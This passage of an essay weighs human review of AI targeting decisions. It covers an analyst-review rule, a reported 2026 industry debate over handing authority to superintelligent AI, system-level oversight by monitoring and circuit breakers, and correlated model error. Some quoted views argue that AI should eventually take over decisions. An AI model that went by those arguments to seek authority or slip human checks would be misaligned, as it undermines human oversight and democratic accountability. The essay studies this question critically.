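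A precise rule also lets the headquarters calculate how much staff time human judgment would take on a larger scale, which it might never do under a flexible standard. At 25 minutes each, 300 recommendations in a ten-hour shift would take 125 hours of work, so the headquarters would need 13 teams. It could then hire them or accept fewer recommendations.

The rule would sometimes make the commander miss a lawful target. If a rocket launcher appears without warning and will drive away in four minutes, no analyst will have examined it, so the commander must refuse the strike. An exception might be reasonable for military equipment that an officer can recognise on a live image, but not for people, whose status is much harder to judge by looking. Defence against incoming missiles would need its own entry in the matrix.

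Parts of the rule are still standards. The legal officer has to decide which changes are "relevant", and the commander has to judge how much civilian harm a target could justify. I can't see how a number fixed in advance for all targets would settle either question well. But the rule can be strict about what must happen before a commander approves a strike while leaving the commander completely free to refuse one. The Cove similarly ends by reminding readers that they can say no.

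### The argument for giving AI the authority

The sample rule assumes that a person should make the final decision. If the AI makes better decisions than the commander, those 70 seconds could make the results worse, since a reviewer of a very accurate system has to catch almost every error to help at all. If the AI is also faster, waiting for a person could lead to deaths.

AI company leaders argued publicly about a broader version of this in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. They reason that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over authority becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, arguing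 that people should drive much less if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

Mills also collected remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said that in safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. The weapons argument is about competition, so it would apply even if the weapons had worse judgment than soldiers. Amodei has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

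Rival executives objected to a handover. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that people should not be okay with one. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea".

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take over the running of institutions. He published *The Silent Consensus* (2026) as his own view, not OpenAI's. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI lab who calls rule by a superintelligence "not my preferred outcome"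 but sees no other option. Even if people are likely to give up authority, it doesn't follow that they should, and treating the outcome as settled could help to bring it about.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei opposes letting AI govern but sees clear benefits in many cases from letting it complete a task by itself, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with Amodei. Axios stood by its report. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks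 it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover to AI, and says that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit.

At least in public, these executives disagree less than the headlines suggest. They reject government by AI, and their companies all sell products that automate more and more decisions. The distinction between governing and completing a task matters more than who won the exchange, and military targeting shows how difficult it is to apply. Approving one strike looks like a task, but a system that approved 13,000 in a month would in effect decide how much civilian harm a country accepts, which is normally up to its government.

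### Is the human checkpoint in the wrong place?

Other critics of human review would keep people in charge but have them oversee the system rather than check every decision. Palmer, who runs national cyber defence for a small island state, thinks that a human checkpoint inside every decision is probably the wrong control. He identifies four elements that rules on human review tend to share: it happens before the decision takes effect, and the reviewer has authority, competence and independence from the AI's output. He would keep the last three but apply them to the oversight system as a whole. Most of the individual checks would be replaced by testing before use, live monitoring, automatic "circuit breakers" that halt a misbehaving system, and review by a genuinely different AI model.

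Palmer makes an exception for a small class of decisions that seriously affect an individual, for which he wants a person who can hear the individual and change the outcome. He criticises a stricter 2025 resolution by the Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of data protection authorities, which holds that oversight is unlikely to be meaningful if people can seek a remedy only after the decision has affected them. Palmer has the better argument for a wrongly blocked bank card, which the bank can unblock in minutes, but the Assembly's principle is clearly right for a strike, because nobody can reverse it.

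In *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don’t?*, Santoro argues that late human intervention is often too slow and inconsistent to be a reliable safeguard, especially in a crisis. One example is a police dispatch system that sends too many officers to minority neighbourhoods. Dispatchers could overrule it case by case, but he would fix the training data and the way the system measures risk. In another example, officers look for a suspicious white van by noticing unusual driving, location and timing. He argues that if these cues are systematic enough to guide people, engineers can build them into the model.

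This is persuasive for the dispatch system, where the same fault recurs every day. It is less persuasive against an enemy who learns which cues the model uses and changes his behaviour. A person may also miss the change, but an officer who can ask a new question has some chance of noticing it. Santoro also wants managers to keep monitoring results, so his proposal would put more emphasis on design without removing people altogether. The sample rule similarly moves most of the work to before the shift or before listing.

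### What an accuracy comparison leaves out

The argument for handing over authority depends on showing that AI decides better than people. AI is improving fast enough that it may well do so in many tasks. But the comparison with self-driving cars is limited because crashes are easy to count. After a strike, an army may never find out whether the man it killed was a fighter, which would leave it no reliable way to compare the commander's decisions with the AI's. Speed is easier to measure, but fast decisions are useful only if they are usually right.

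Even with perfect records, accuracy would not settle questions of legitimacy. An AI might estimate better than any officer that a strike will kill three civilians. Whether the target is worth three lives is a different kind of question, and citizens have a claim to have it answered by people they can remove. Amodei makes a similar argument by comparing rule by AI to autocracy, which isn't acceptable just because it is efficient. According to The Cove, the legitimacy of every Australian strike comes from the Australian people.

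But legitimacy does not require a person to approve every shot. An elected government can authorise a ship's guns to fire at missiles automatically, and can withdraw that authority later. To do so, it needs to understand what it has delegated. Altman warned the UN Security Council in September that AI systems could make decisions that people no longer understand or control. If that happened, a parliament might still have the power to withdraw the authority but not know when to use it.

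Another common reply is that a human can be held accountable. After his platoon fired at the wrong place, Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. No AI system can do that in a way that matters to the wounded, because it has no career or liberty to lose. But someone can answer for having authorised the system, as with the Harpy, so this reply supports naming a responsible officer for every system more than requiring a human decision every time.

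Correlated error, in which many decisions go wrong together for the same reason, is a practical objection even to a very accurate AI. Suppose 100 headquarters must each identify a disguised building. If officers make mistakes 5% of the time, independently of one another, about five headquarters will get it wrong, and there is almost no chance that 20 will. If all 100 use the same model, which is fooled by 2% of disguises, the average number of mistakes falls to two, but there is a 2% chance that every headquarters is wrong at once. An enemy who discovers a disguise that works will use it everywhere, and the 2% error rate will no longer be a reliable guide to how often the model is wrong.

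Human errors can be correlated too, as when everyone relies on the same outdated database. Palmer accepts that the same error repeated at scale is the distinctive risk of AI, but he thinks testing, monitoring and circuit breakers control it better than a person checking each decision. That depends on someone noticing the error quickly. A bank that wrongly blocks thousands of cards will hear about it within the hour, but an army that bombs the wrong buildings may not find out so soon. A second model would help only if it made different mistakes, and it may not if both learned from similar data.

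An army could reduce the risk by using different models in different areas, and by having people judge a random share of cases before they see the AI's answer. This would take more staff, but it would show how often the people and the model disagree and, when later evidence established the truth, which of them had been right.
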